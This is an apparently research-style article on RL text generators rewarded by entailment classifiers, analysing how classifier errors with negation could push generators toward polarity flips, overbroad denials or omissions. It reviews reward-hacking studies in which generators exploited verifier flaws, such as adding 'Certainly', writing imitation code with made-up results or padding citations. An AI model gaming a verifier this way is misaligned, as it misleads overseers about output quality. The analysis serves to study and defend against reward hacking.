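average reward = a × Σ π(y) × log [ π₀(y) × E(y)^k / π(y) ], where k = (1 − a) / a

Let Z be the sum of π₀(y) × E(y)^k over all possible summaries, and define a new distribution:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × E(y)^k / Z

The average reward then equals a × log Z minus a times the KL divergence between π and π*. Z does not depend on the current generator, and the divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ, is zero if they are the same and positive otherwise, so the best possible generator is π*. It multiplies each summary's starting probability by its entailment probability to the power k, then rescales the results to add up to 1. When a is 0.1, k is 9, and when a is 0.2, k is 4.

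### A worked example

Suppose an article reports that a drug did not relieve migraine, and the generator can write only two summaries: the faithful "The drug did not relieve migraine" and its polarity flip, "The drug relieved migraine". Suppose also that the classifier penalizes the word "not", scoring the faithful summary 0.6 and the flip 0.9, and that the generator writes the flip 5% of the time before training.

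| Step | a = 0.1 | a = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting odds of the flip (0.05 / 0.95) | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| Factor from the classifier, (0.9 / 0.6)^k | 38.4 | 5.1 |
| Odds at the optimum | 2.02 | 0.27 |
| Probability of the flip at the optimum | 67% | 21% |

The reward makes the generator more likely to produce whichever summary the classifier scores higher, whether or not the classifier is right. If the classifier instead gives the faithful summary 0.9 and the flip 0.6, the flip's probability falls from 5% to 0.1% with the weaker penalty and to 1% with the stronger one.

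Because the reward uses the logarithm of the score, only the ratio of the two scores matters. Scores of 0.02 and 0.03 have the same effect as 0.6 and 0.9. If a classifier gives nearly everything a high score, the ratios are close to 1 and have little effect. With scores of 0.97 and 0.99 and a = 0.1, the flip rises only from 5% to 6%.

Real training may not reach this optimum, because the generator learns only from the summaries it writes during training and has far more than two to choose from. The calculation therefore shows only the direction and possible size of the reward's effect on the generator.

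### Equal scores and reversed scores

If the classifier gives the faithful summary and the flip the same score, the flip stays at 5% for any value of a, so training neither encourages nor corrects reversals. If the classifier scores the flip higher, as in the worked example, training makes reversals more common.

If the classifier gives the faithful summary and the flipped one the same score, any other part of the reward can determine which one the generator favors. Suppose a developer adds a reward for appealing headlines, and the flipped summary scores 0.2 higher on it because it says the drug works. With a = 0.1, this multiplies the odds of the flip by e^(0.2/0.1), or 7.4, and raises its probability from 5% to 28%. If the classifier instead gave the faithful summary 0.9 and the flipped one 0.6, that difference would outweigh the headline reward and lower the flip's probability to about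 2%.

A classifier that misses an error can also do harm even when it provides the only reward, if correct answers are hard to produce. In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) trained small generators to complete Sudoku grids, using a classifier's estimate that the grid was valid as the reward. In one experiment, nearly all the invalid grids in the classifier's training data repeated a number in the last nine cells. The classifier learned to detect this repetition and scored 99.9% on its test data. Early in the generator's training, among grids without such repetition, valid ones received an average reward of 0.999 and invalid ones 0.983. Because valid grids earned so little extra reward, 92.8% of the generator's grids without such repetition were invalid.

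In another of their experiments, the classifier's training data had a more specific flaw. Of the million training grids, 500 (0.05%) were invalid but labelled valid, and these were the only grids that ended in 7. The classifier was 99.3% accurate on test data, but it accepted every one of 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7. After reinforcement learning, about 85% of the generator's grids ended in 7 and fewer than 15% were valid. A generator trained only to imitate the grids labelled valid, including the 500 invalid ones, produced valid grids 74.7% of the time.

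Entailments with a negation word are also rare in MultiNLI, so a classifier's errors on them can go unnoticed in the same way. But Sudoku puzzles were difficult for the generator to solve, and it had found an ending that earned a high reward on any of them. A summarizer can usually copy a faithful denial from the article, so a shortcut would add less to its reward.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) compared different patterns of verifier error on sums with decimals. When the verifier made random mistakes, the models learned more slowly but reached about the same accuracy. Consistent false acceptances did more damage. When the verifier accepted any answer containing "Certainly", the models added the word and stopped improving too early. When it accepted any answer containing "python", they wrote imitation code with made-up results, and accuracy fell almost to zero.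 A verifier that accepted wrong answers on only one side of the true value also did more harm than one that accepted them on both sides, even though it made fewer mistakes at the start.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest comparison between a blind verifier and one that ranks worse texts above better ones. The generator in the study explained why an access-control rule had allowed or blocked an action, and a program computed exactly which facts had determined each decision. The program's output made it possible to measure how often a verifier ranked the worse of two explanations higher, counting a tie as half an error.

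A verifier that checked only whether the explanation named the right decision had an error rate of 50.4%, no better than chance. It soon gave every explanation full marks, so the generator learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps, and the true quality of its explanations hardly changed (0.731 before and 0.714 after). Another verifier checked whether the cited facts were enough to determine the decision, but not whether each of them was needed. Its error rate was only 20.8%, yet it did more damage, because the generator learned to cite almost everything. The verifier's score rose to 0.940 while true quality fell to 0.667. Errors that didn't change the ranking of explanations did no harm. When the experiment was repeated with other models and settings, the size of the damage varied, but its direction was the same in all ten runs.

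For negation, then, a classifier's overall accuracy matters less than whether it ranks a false claim above the true claims that compete with it.

### Four ways to mishandle a denial

The table applies this to four changes a generator might make. The last two columns describe the classifier errors covered in earlier sections, which are ignoring "not" and treating it as a sign of contradiction.

| Change | Source | Generator writes | If the classifier ignores "not" | If "not" signals contradiction |
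|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a true negation | "The drug did not relieve migraine" | "The drug relieved migraine" | no pressure, no correction | pressure to make the change |
| Inserting a false negation | "The drug relieved migraine" | "The drug did not relieve migraine" | no pressure, no correction | correction |
| Broadening a denial | "The drug did not relieve migraine" | "The drug did not relieve pain" | no pressure, no correction | little effect, since both versions contain "not" |
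| Leaving the denial out | "The drug did not relieve migraine" | "The trial enrolled 200 patients" | little effect | pressure to make the change |

Dropping a true negation increases the generator's reward only if the classifier's bias against negated hypotheses outweighs its other biases. Older classifiers also tended to predict contradiction when only one of the two texts contained a negation, which would lower the score of "The drug relieved migraine" if the source were just the negated version of that sentence. A full article contains both negated and affirmative sentences, so this mismatch is a weak signal, and the bias against "not" in the summary may determine the score. The risk is probably greater when the article expresses the denial without a negation word. For example, "The bridge has not reopened" is faithful to an article that says the bridge "remains closed", but it contains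 a negation cue that the article lacks.

Inserting a false negation is the change a generator is least likely to learn from the classifier's reward alone. The best-documented bias lowers the scores of negated claims, which discourages this error. A classifier that ignores "not" gives a claim the same score with or without it, so another reward could determine whether the generator produces false negations.

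How strongly a classifier favors a broadened denial depends on the competing output. A classifier that treats "not" as an upward context will accept the step from "did not relieve migraine" to "did not relieve pain", as BERT almost always did on MoNLI. It should also accept an exact copy of the source, so it should score copying and broadening about equally. But it is likely to score a true claim that is narrower than the source, such as "The drug did not relieve severe migraine", below the false claim about pain.

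A summarizer may also learn to broaden claims because generalizing or omitting details is usually safe in affirmative sentences, which are most of what it writes. If it does the same in negated sentences, it denies more than the source does, and a classifier that makes the same mistake will not correct it. For example, shortening "The firm recalled no vaccines in Canada" to "The firm recalled no vaccines" removes a detail but makes the claim stronger.

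A generator that gets low scores for sentences with "not" can leave out the denial and report something else from the article, without saying anything false. Adding this option to the worked example shows how it competes with the flip. The starting probabilities and scores are again invented.

| Summary | Score | Before training | Optimum, a = 0.1 | Optimum, a = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The drug did not relieve migraine" | 0.60 | 75% | 5% | 33% |
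| "The drug relieved migraine" | 0.90 | 5% | 13% | 11% |
| "The trial enrolled 200 patients" | 0.95 | 20% | 82% | 56% |

With the weaker penalty, the flip has a probability of 13% instead of 67%, because most of the probability goes to a safe, true sentence. But the generator now almost never reports the result faithfully. An entailment reward cannot detect this loss because it scores only the claims in the summary, not what the summary leaves out.

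### What trained summarizers did

The results of Roit and colleagues mostly favor entailment rewards. Three people rated each summary, and the summaries covered 100 articles. The table compares the generator before reinforcement learning with the two trained versions. The version with a = 0.1 also produced unlikely words more often during training, so the penalty does not explain all of the difference between the two trained versions.

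| Measure | Before | a = 0.2 | a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier: entailed by the article | 63.9% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
| People: fully supported by the article | 27.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
| People: captures the main idea | 61.6% | 70.6% | 78.0% |
| People: concise | 35.0% | 45.3% | 61.0% |
| Average length in tokens | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |
| Summary words that also occur in the article | 68.9% | 72.1% | 75.0% |

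The summaries became shorter and took more of their words from the article, but they did not copy long passages. People judged the summaries to be faithful more often as the classifier's influence on the generator increased. A larger share also captured the main idea, which suggests that the generator did not generally drop important findings to reduce the risk of error, although the overall share could have risen even if the generator dropped negative findings more often.

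Human raters were much stricter than the classifier. For the version with a = 0.1, a majority of raters found unsupported content in 39 of the 100 summaries. In 28 of those, the unsupported content was a small addition, usually a name, number, place or job title. For example, one summary correctly called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, which the article did not mention. The classifier accepted most additions of this kind. Only five summaries contained contradictions, and the paper does not report whether any involved negation. An overly broad denial would probably not be among those five, because it usually goes beyond the article without contradicting it.

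Roit and colleagues also followed summaries of 200 articles during training with a = 0.2 and examined 60 cases in which the classifier's verdict changed, nearly always from rejection to acceptance. In 27 cases, the generator had left out a detail such as a time, place or cause. In 16, it had changed the main claim, and in 13 it had replaced a detail with something broader, as when astronauts who "landed in Florida" became astronauts who "returned to Earth". Some summaries changed in more than one way. Leaving out or broadening details would produce overbroad denials under a negation. The researchers did not separate negated sentences from affirmative ones, so it is unknown whether this happened.

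One printed example involves negative statements. An early summary had an official saying that the militant group Boko Haram was "no longer a threat" after an attack on a mosque. A later summary, which the classifier accepted, had an official denying that the group was behind the attack. The reward evidently did not stop the generator from writing about denials, but one example is not enough to tell whether denials became rarer.

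Smaller generators raised their classifier scores more crudely, by writing shorter summaries. When Roit and colleagues trained a T5 model with 220 million parameters instead of 11 billion, its summaries shrank to half the length of those written by journalists.

*Efficient (Soft) Q-Learning for Text Generation with Limited Good Data* (Guo, Tan and colleagues, 2021) reports a more extreme version of the same tendency. The generator had to write a sentence that followed from an SNLI photo caption. Its reward combined an entailment score with two measures meant to keep the language natural. The classifier accepted about 80% of the sentences from a generator trained only to imitate examples, and about 96% after reinforcement learning. All 15 printed outputs are short and affirmative, and most are broader than the caption. From a caption about a young woman celebrating a strike at bowling, the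 generator wrote "a young woman is present". None of the 15 captions contains a negation, so the generator had none to drop, broaden or avoid. A simplified version of the method produced a single token each time, and the classifier accepted about 95% of them.

Rewards for factual accuracy have the same weakness in longer answers. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) used a language model to split each answer into claims and check them against web search results. When they rewarded only the share of supported claims, the generator wrote shorter, less detailed answers, because one correct fact scores as high as fifty. In early experiments, it also went off topic. Asked who Leon Wildes was, it answered that he was an immigration attorney, then listed correct facts about immigration law.

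They corrected this by adding one reward for the number of supported claims and another for answers that a language model judged better than the original generator's. The trained generator's hallucination rate was 23.1 percentage points lower than the original's, and it gave 23% more factual statements. With such additions, a generator loses more reward when it leaves out a denial. They do not help with a false denial that the verifier accepts, because it counts as another supported claim.

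### Weak and strong verifiers

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much the quality of a language-model verifier matters. Each medical or scientific question came with a rubric listing what a good answer should contain, and the verifier decided which items the answer satisfied. The weak verifier was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different companies, none of them used in training, checked the verdicts.

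Throughout training, the researchers tracked what share of the verifier's newly credited rubric items all three judges rejected. With the weak verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it did not trend upward, but it still ranged from 15% to 21% in medicine and from 19% to 28% in science.

The researchers sorted 53,447 cases in which the verifier wrongly gave credit by cause. In 36.0%, the answer satisfied only part of a requirement. In 34.6%, the verifier credited something the answer had not stated, and in 29.4% it accepted a related idea or an answer that only matched the topic. None of these categories concerns negation, which is some evidence that reversed claims were not a major route to reward. The evidence is not conclusive, because the categories came from grouping error descriptions written by a language model.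 A missing qualifier, which can turn a narrow denial into a broad one, would fall in the second category. Rubrics also mostly check whether an answer mentions something, which gives a generator little reason to alter a denial.

Strong language models have not entirely replaced the older classifiers. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Correcting RAG*, used a RoBERTa classifier trained on MultiNLI to guide a search over possible answers. The search favours answers whose sentences are entailed by the retrieved evidence and heavily penalizes contradictions. It does not retrain the generator, so the generator does not learn to produce what the classifier scores highly, but a classifier biased in the wrong direction can still determine which answer the user sees. Each sentence keeps only its best score across the evidence, so the search can miss a contradiction, as in the bridge example.

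### A reward for radiology reports

Chest X-ray reports are a good place to look for polarity errors because they mostly state that a condition is or is not present. In *Improving Factual Completeness and Consistency of Image-to-Text Radiology Report Generation*, Miura, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained a generator to write such reports from the images and compared its output with radiologists' reports.

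Their simpler reward counts matching entities, such as the names of diseases and parts of the body. It is completely blind to polarity. "There is a pleural effusion" (fluid around the lungs) and "There is no pleural effusion" name the same entities and earn the same credit. The researchers therefore added an entailment classifier to keep the generator from reporting too much disease. For an entity e in a sentence h, the method finds the most similar sentence p in the other report and applies this rule:

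- credit is 1 if the other report also contains e and the classifier does not label p and h a contradiction;
- credit is 1 if the classifier labels them an entailment;
- credit is 0 otherwise.

The average credit over the entities in the generated report gives a precision score, and the average over those in the radiologist's report gives a recall score. The reward is their harmonic mean. The recall score penalizes a generator for leaving out a denial, which the reward of Roit and colleagues does not do.

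Miura and colleagues evaluated the reports with a separate program that determines whether a report describes each of five conditions as present. If the radiologist wrote that there was no edema and the generator wrote that there was, this counts as a false finding. The table converts their precision and recall figures into findings per 100 conditions that the radiologists reported as present. All three versions were also rewarded for general similarity to the radiologist's report. MIMIC-CXR and Open-i are collections of X-ray reports.

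| Reward | MIMIC-CXR, correct | MIMIC-CXR, false | Open-i, correct | Open-i, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity only | 68 | 78 | 47 | 51 |
| With matching entities | 73 | 85 | 54 | 68 |
| With matching entities and the contradiction check | 65 | 64 | 47 | 49 |

The polarity-blind reward made the generator report more conditions, both correctly and falsely. The contradiction check removed about a quarter of the false findings in each collection, but also removed some correct ones. Of the published training results discussed here, these come closest to measuring how a reward affects polarity. They support the argument that a reward that ignores polarity lets false positive findings increase, and that a classifier that detects some of the contradictions reduces them. The measure does not separate polarity flips from findings the radiologist never mentioned, since both count as false.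 Some of the differences may also be due to random variation between training runs.

The rule gives a matching entity full credit unless the classifier detects a contradiction, so "neutral" earns as much as "entailment". In one example, the radiologist wrote that mild edema "cannot be excluded". The generator trained with the contradiction check wrote "There is mild pulmonary edema", while the one trained only on similarity wrote "There is no pulmonary edema". Both statements are more certain than the radiologist's, but neither clearly contradicts it. If the classifier labels both neutral, both earn the same credit for "edema", and the reward would not distinguish between a possible condition, a definite one and an absent one.

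The classifier was 77.8% accurate on radiology sentences. Miura and colleagues had trained it on data that included 2,000 automatically collected examples in which one sentence negates another, so it was probably better at detecting simple reversals than a classifier trained only on general text. It could still mislabel a contradiction as neutral, in which case the generator would keep its credit for the reversed finding.

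### How likely polarity flips are in practice

No one appears to have published counts of how often a generator drops, inserts or broadens a negation as its entailment reward increases during training. The claim that generators learn to exploit a classifier's errors with negation is therefore inferred from measured classifier errors, the mathematics of the reward, and experiments in which generators exploited other errors. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a system for inserting known biases into a verifier and observing how a generator responds, so a direct experiment is feasible.

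Outright reversals will probably be few, because a generator can get a high score more easily by copying the source, paraphrasing it closely, or saying less. Generators in several of the experiments above did one or the other. A copied denial may score well with a classifier that penalizes "not", because the same sentence is in the source. In the worked example, adding one safe alternative reduced the flip from 67% to 13%.

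A fluent generator also rarely reverses the meaning of what it has just read. If the flip starts at 0.1% instead of 5%, scores of 0.6 and 0.9 raise it only to about 4% with a = 0.1 and to 0.5% with a = 0.2. Sampling can make flips rarer still. In their runs with a = 0.2, Roit and colleagues used a sampling setting that strongly favours likely words. If a flip depends on a single word with a probability of 5%, that setting reduces its chance to about 1 in 18,000, so training would almost never reward it. Egashira and colleagues likewise found that rare wrong patterns tended to fade when they occurred with wrong answers. But their verifier always gave correct answers full reward, so that result does not cover a classifier that scores the correct answer lower.

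A flip can also take over when it starts out rare. Only about 0.1% of the Sudoku grids used to train Pang and colleagues' generator ended in 7, yet that ending came to dominate its output. To grow from 0.1% to 50%, a flip must score 2.2 times as high as the faithful summary when a is 0.1, or 5.6 times as high when a is 0.2. Slight biases will not produce such ratios, but confident errors like BERT's on negated hypotheses can. For example, if a faithful denial scores 0.1 and its flip scores 0.9, the ratio is 9.

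A generator can learn to produce overbroad denials more easily than reversals. Summarizers routinely omit and generalize details, so overbroad denials have a high probability from the start. They also closely resemble the source, and a classifier that treats "not" as an upward context will accept them.

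## Repairs to the classifier and tests of the reward

A developer who uses an entailment classifier as a reward can retrain it to handle negation better, replace it with a verifier that works differently, or keep it and check its scores for inconsistencies. Most published repairs fix one of the classifier's errors and leave the others. The studies below mostly measure accuracy on test sets. Only one used a classifier trained on extra negation examples to reward a generator, and it did not measure how much those examples helped.

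### Teaching negation before entailment

BERT often fills a blank with the same word whether or not the sentence contains "not". Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding by Understanding Not*, tried to correct this before the model learned to label entailment pairs. A program negated sentences from Wikipedia, and a native speaker judged 94 out of 100 of the results correct. BERT then received an original sentence followed by its negation, with one word hidden, as in "Humans have a rational soul. Humans do not have a rational ___". If the first sentence is true, "soul" makes the second one false. The training therefore lowers the probability p of that word by minimizing an unlikelihood loss:

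loss = −log (1 − p)

The loss is 2.3 when p is 0.9 and 0.1 when p is 0.1. The original sentence has to come first because a negated sentence on its own may well be true. In other examples, the second sentence repeated the first, and training kept BERT's predictions close to their previous values so that the model would not lose its ability to complete affirmative sentences.

The resulting model, BERTNOT, gave the ruled-out answer for 11.9% of negated Wikidata facts, down from 21.4%, and did about as well as before on the affirmative versions. Little of this improvement carried over to entailment. Rezaei and Blanco got a similar result with a different training task. They showed the model pairs of sentences, such as "The computer screen stayed blank" and "It didn't display any images", and trained it to tell whether the second sentence was the original or had its polarity reversed, as in "It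 displayed some images". The table shows accuracy in percent on the pairs to which Hossain and colleagues added "not", after the usual training on each corpus.

| Model | Extra training | RTE | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common label | not applicable | 78.9 | 56.5 | 39.3 |
| BERT (Hosseini and colleagues) | none | 65.5 | 44.2 | 60.6 |
| BERT (Hosseini and colleagues) | unlikelihood | 74.5 | 46.0 | 60.9 |
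| BERT (Rezaei and Blanco) | none | 52.7 | 44.8 | 63.5 |
| BERT (Rezaei and Blanco) | flipped sentences | 74.5 | 47.4 | 65.0 |
| BERT, large | none | 53.4 | 50.0 | 67.5 |
| BERT, large | flipped sentences | 78.9 | 52.7 | 67.7 |
| RoBERTa, large | none | 84.7 | 56.0 | 69.9 |
| RoBERTa, large | flipped sentences | 87.2 | 56.5 | 69.9 |

The large gains are all on RTE, where 79% of the negated pairs are non-entailments. The large BERT ended up with exactly the accuracy of a model that always answers "not entailment". It may have given that answer to nearly every pair with an added "not", but it cannot have given it to all the original pairs too, because it still scored well above chance on them. Hosseini and colleagues print six pairs on which BERT and BERTNOT disagree, and in five of them the training changed the answer from entailment to non-entailment. One of those changes was a mistake, in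 which BERTNOT answered "not entailment" for the premise that a vaccine "did not bring polio under control" and the hypothesis that polio is not under control.

A classifier that shifts in this way accepts fewer false denials. It may also reject more true denials, and a generator would then receive less reward for reporting them.

Hosseini and colleagues suspect that training on the hundreds of thousands of pairs in SNLI and MultiNLI erased what BERT had learned about negation. They tried mixing unlikelihood examples into that training, but it did not help. Another possible explanation is that a model can label most of the pairs correctly without working out what "not" applies to, so the training does nothing to preserve that skill.

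Later work widened the range of negation cues. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* used 214 cues to train models to predict from one sentence whether the next would contain a negation. It tested them on CondaQA, a set of questions about passages that crowdworkers had reworded, changed in scope or stripped of their negation. Training on cues such as "unable" and "careless" raised the large BERT's accuracy from 46.8% to 50.1%, while training on single words such as "not" raised it only to 48.3%. Rezaei and Blanco's best model answered 68.3% of the same questions correctly, but it answered correctly for the original passage and all three edits in only 34.8% of cases.

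These methods act on the underlying language model, and so does the training Yoon and colleagues used to make Gemma exaggerate its response to negation. The MoNLI experiments showed that training directly on negated entailment pairs has a much larger effect, though the models learned a narrow rule from it.

### Breaking the link between negation words and contradiction

In FEVER, "did not" appears mostly in refuted claims, so a classifier can guess the verdict from the claim alone. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, removed this shortcut by pairing each claim with two nearly identical pieces of evidence that lead to different verdicts.

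Their dataset, VitaminC, comes from the edit history of Wikipedia. Annotators read about 305,000 edited sentences and found that 107,056 of the edits changed a fact. Where possible, they then wrote one claim that the old sentence supports and the new one refutes, and another for which the reverse is true. One edit replaced a statement that spayed animals tend to gain weight with one calling this a superstition "not based on fact". The old sentence supports the claim "Spayed animals gain weight", and the new one refutes it. The researchers added 163,180 pairs based on invented changes to FEVER's evidence, such as the one in which Aristotle stayed away from Athens.

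The table shows results for ALBERT, a relative of BERT, in two sizes. The first column of scores gives the percentage of FEVER claims for which the model changed its verdict when the evidence changed. The other columns give accuracy in percent. Symmetric FEVER, which includes the Aristotle pairs, is the test with reversed claims and evidence. The adversarial claims come from teams trying to fool FEVER systems.

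| Model | Training data | Verdict changed | FEVER | Symmetric FEVER | Adversarial claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT, base | FEVER | 55.5 | 95.1 | 81.2 | 62.0 |
| ALBERT, base | FEVER and VitaminC | 85.9 | 94.2 | 91.6 | 68.8 |
| ALBERT, xlarge | FEVER | 64.6 | 96.5 | 87.1 | 72.6 |
| ALBERT, xlarge | FEVER and VitaminC | 90.9 | 96.1 | 94.8 | 80.9 |

Adding VitaminC lowered the FEVER score by less than one point, one of the smallest losses among repairs for classifiers that rely too little on the evidence. It is unclear how much it helps with negation, because these scores combine every kind of factual change. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) estimates that about 47% of the real edits change a number. The dataset also teaches little about the direction of inference, since an edit from one figure to another does not show whether "no vaccines" supports "no medicines".

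Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) leaves the training data alone and changes what the training minimizes. Sagawa and colleagues applied it to their six MultiNLI groups, formed by label and negation word. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, so a group with less than 1% of the examples hardly matters. Group DRO looks for the model parameters θ that make the worst group's loss as small as possible:

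minimize over θ: max [ L₁(θ), L₂(θ), …, L₆(θ) ]

Here L₁ to L₆ are the average losses in the six groups. In practice, the algorithm gives each group a weight. After every step it raises the weights of groups with high losses, rescales the six weights to add up to 1, and multiplies each example's effect on the model by its group's weight.

This did almost nothing for a BERT model that had already fitted every training example, because all six losses were then close to zero. With early stopping, accuracy in the worst group rose from 66.0% to 77.7%, while average accuracy fell from 82.8% to 81.4%. A simpler remedy, sampling equally from each group, left worst-group accuracy at 64.8%, below that of ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues explain that equal sampling overemphasized the rare group, so the model fitted it at the expense of the others.

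The gain matters for a reward because ordinary classifiers are often confident when they get negated hypotheses wrong, and confident errors produce the large score ratios that change a generator's behaviour. Jones and colleagues found that discarding low-confidence answers improved accuracy in every group for models trained with group DRO. On MultiNLI the method needs only a word list to form the groups, but the list omits "not", and the groups ignore scope and which noun is more general. A developer could define groups by the direction of inference instead, but would need new examples to fill them, because MultiNLI has almost no downward inferences.

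Adding examples by hand gives smaller gains. *Analyzing and Mitigating Negation Artifacts using Data Augmentation* (2025) used such examples to raise a small classifier's accuracy on entailments containing a negation from 80.5% to 84.2%, but automatically generated examples did better for all three labels. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) used synthetic sentences to improve text embeddings, the vectors that search systems compare to find relevant passages. Better embeddings could help a faithfulness metric retrieve the passage that denies a claim. A language model trained on the same sentences also handled negation better, but became slightly worse at mathematics.

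### Verifiers that build a proof

A natural-logic verifier compares the claim with the evidence phrase by phrase, then applies a fixed rule to those comparisons to reach a verdict. In *ProoFVer*, Krishna, Riedel and Vlachos (2021) trained a language model to write out the comparisons. For each pair of phrases, the model chooses one of six relations adapted from MacCartney and Manning. Equivalence means that the phrases say the same thing, and forward entailment means that the evidence phrase is more specific. Negation and alternation are two ways the phrases can exclude each other, as "novel" excludes "short story". Independence means that neither phrase settles whether the other applies.

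Aly, Strong and Vlachos (2023), in *QA-NatVer*, replaced the trained proof writer with yes-or-no questions to a language model, such as whether one phrase is a paraphrase or a negation of another. In one of their examples, a claim says that a writer "was incapable of writing", and the evidence says "She also wrote four books". The proof runs as follows:

1. The verdict starts at "supports".
2. The writer's name in the claim matches her name in the evidence. The relation is equivalence, so the verdict stays at "supports".
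3. The system compares "was incapable of writing" with "She also wrote four books". The model answers yes to the question about negation, which moves the verdict to "refutes".
4. No phrases remain, so the final verdict is "refutes".

The rule that turns relations into a verdict cannot learn a bias toward negation words, but the steps that supply its input can. If the system splits the phrase in step 3, it compares "was incapable" with "She also wrote four" and "of writing" with "books". Neither pair is clearly related, so the verdict becomes "not enough info". QA-NatVer therefore tries many ways of dividing the claim and keeps the proof with the highest score. Half of that score is the model's direct judgement of whether the full evidence supports the full claim. Removing this judgement lowered accuracy by 3.7 points, so the choice of proof still depends partly on the kind of unexplained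 verdict that the proof was meant to replace.

Two of ProoFVer's mistakes involve negation. The claim "Psych is neither a drama nor comedy" was false because the evidence described Psych as a comedy drama. ProoFVer matched "neither" and "nor" with separate phrases and marked each as a negation. The first moved the verdict to "refutes" and the second moved it back to "supports". The other claim was that a song "is mistakenly attributed to DJ Fresh". ProoFVer accepted it on evidence that the song is his, and produced the same relations when the researchers deleted "mistakenly".

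Systems can also get the direction of inference wrong. Suppose the claim is "The children are not holding plants" and the evidence says that they are not holding flowers. A system that compares "plants" with "flowers" in isolation finds that the evidence is more specific and keeps the verdict at "supports". This is wrong because "not" reverses the direction of inference, and the children could be holding another kind of plant. MacCartney and Manning's program adjusted each relation for its context. In ProoFVer and QA-NatVer, the final rule uses only the list of relations, so the language model has to make that adjustment when it chooses them.

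Both systems do well when the wording of a claim is misleading. On Symmetric FEVER, ProoFVer scored 81.7%, against 68.5% for the best conventional system in the same study. QA-NatVer scored 85.8% with the language model Flan-T5, after training on only 32 claims. However, an ordinary DeBERTa classifier trained on SNLI, MultiNLI and 32 FEVER claims scored 83.1%, so the proof added less than three points.

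The proofs are also less reliable than the verdicts. Aly and colleagues had people check 114 relations from the two systems' proofs of 20 claims, and found that 87.8% of QA-NatVer's relations were correct, compared with 63.4% of ProoFVer's. A proof had about three steps, so if errors were independent, about a quarter of ProoFVer's proofs would be entirely correct. Yet its verdicts on FEVER are right almost 80% of the time. Aly and colleagues suspect that ProoFVer learned shortcuts from its training proofs, which a program had generated using rules of thumb. One rule assigned the negation relation whenever two phrases matched except for a negation word.

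The verifier's speed also matters, because reinforcement learning runs it on every text the generator writes. To check about 20,000 claims, DeBERTa took 21 minutes, QA-NatVer 89 and ProoFVer 185.

### Counterfactual training of reward models

Many generators learn from a reward model, a network trained to give the higher score to whichever of two answers people preferred. Such models also learn shortcuts, such as giving higher scores to long or neatly formatted answers. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reduces this by preparing edited versions of the preferred answers before training, then measuring how much the edits change the model's scores as it learns.

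Let m be the score of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. The edits change the preferred answer's formatting, length or tone but keep its content, and the method recalculates m for each edited version. An example's sensitivity s is the average change in m, plus a penalty for edits that reverse the preference. The example then counts in training with the weight

w = max (0.1, 1 − s)

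If the only edit lowers m from 1.0 to 0.6, s is 0.4 and the weight is 0.6. Accuracy on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, rose from 69.0% to 73.1% for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 72.2% to 74.2% for one with 8 billion. The sensitivities have to be recalculated during training, because keeping the values from before training lowered the smaller model's score to 66.4%.

For negation, this approach covers only half of what a reward needs. The method would work as it stands for edits that keep the meaning, such as changing "is open" to "is not closed", but not for polarity flips, which should change the score substantially. Applied to flips, the same formula would reduce the weight of the examples in which the model's score had correctly changed. A version for flips would have to penalize scores that stay the same.

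Liu and colleagues have not yet tried their reward models in interactive training. Schuster and colleagues used a VitaminC classifier to evaluate a generator's sentences but did not train the generator on the classifier's scores. In their radiology study, Miura and colleagues rewarded a generator with a classifier trained on extra negation examples. They did not compare it with the same classifier trained without those examples, so the effect of that repair on the generator is unknown.

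### A claim and its denial

Since no repair comes with evidence of this kind, a developer has to test the reward directly. One check needs no labelled data. If a source is consistent, it cannot entail both a claim c and its denial, so with E for the probability of entailment,

E(c) + E(not c) ≤ 1

A three-label classifier's probabilities for entailment, contradiction and neutral add up to 1. If it gives "The drug relieved migraine" an entailment probability of 0.85, at most 0.15 is left for contradiction. A source that contradicts this claim entails its denial, "The drug did not relieve migraine", so the denial's entailment probability should also be at most 0.15. If the classifier gives the denial 0.70, the two entailment probabilities add up to 1.55, and at least one of them is wrong regardless of the source.

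The check does not reveal which score is wrong, and whether training helps or hurts depends on which one it is. With the reward of Roit and colleagues and the weaker KL penalty (a = 0.1), the optimum multiplies the odds of the affirmative claim over the denial by (0.85 / 0.70)⁹, or 5.7. If the affirmative claim is faithful and the generator starts by writing the denial 5% of the time, training reduces that to 0.9%. If the denial is faithful and the affirmative claim starts at 5%, training raises the false claim to 23%.

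A low sum does not prove that the classifier handles negation correctly. The table gives invented scores for a source that contains the sentence "The bridge is not open".

| Classifier | "The bridge is not open" | "The bridge is open" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| Ignores "not" | 0.95 | 0.93 | 1.88 |
| Treats "not" as a sign of contradiction | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Gives every claim a low score | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

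Only the classifier that ignores "not" fails. The other two pass even though they score the false claim higher than the true one, which is a more dangerous error for a reward. The last classifier's low scores don't prevent this error, because the reward depends on the ratio of the two scores. The developer should also take sentences directly from the sources, including negated ones, and confirm that each scores well above its polarity flip.

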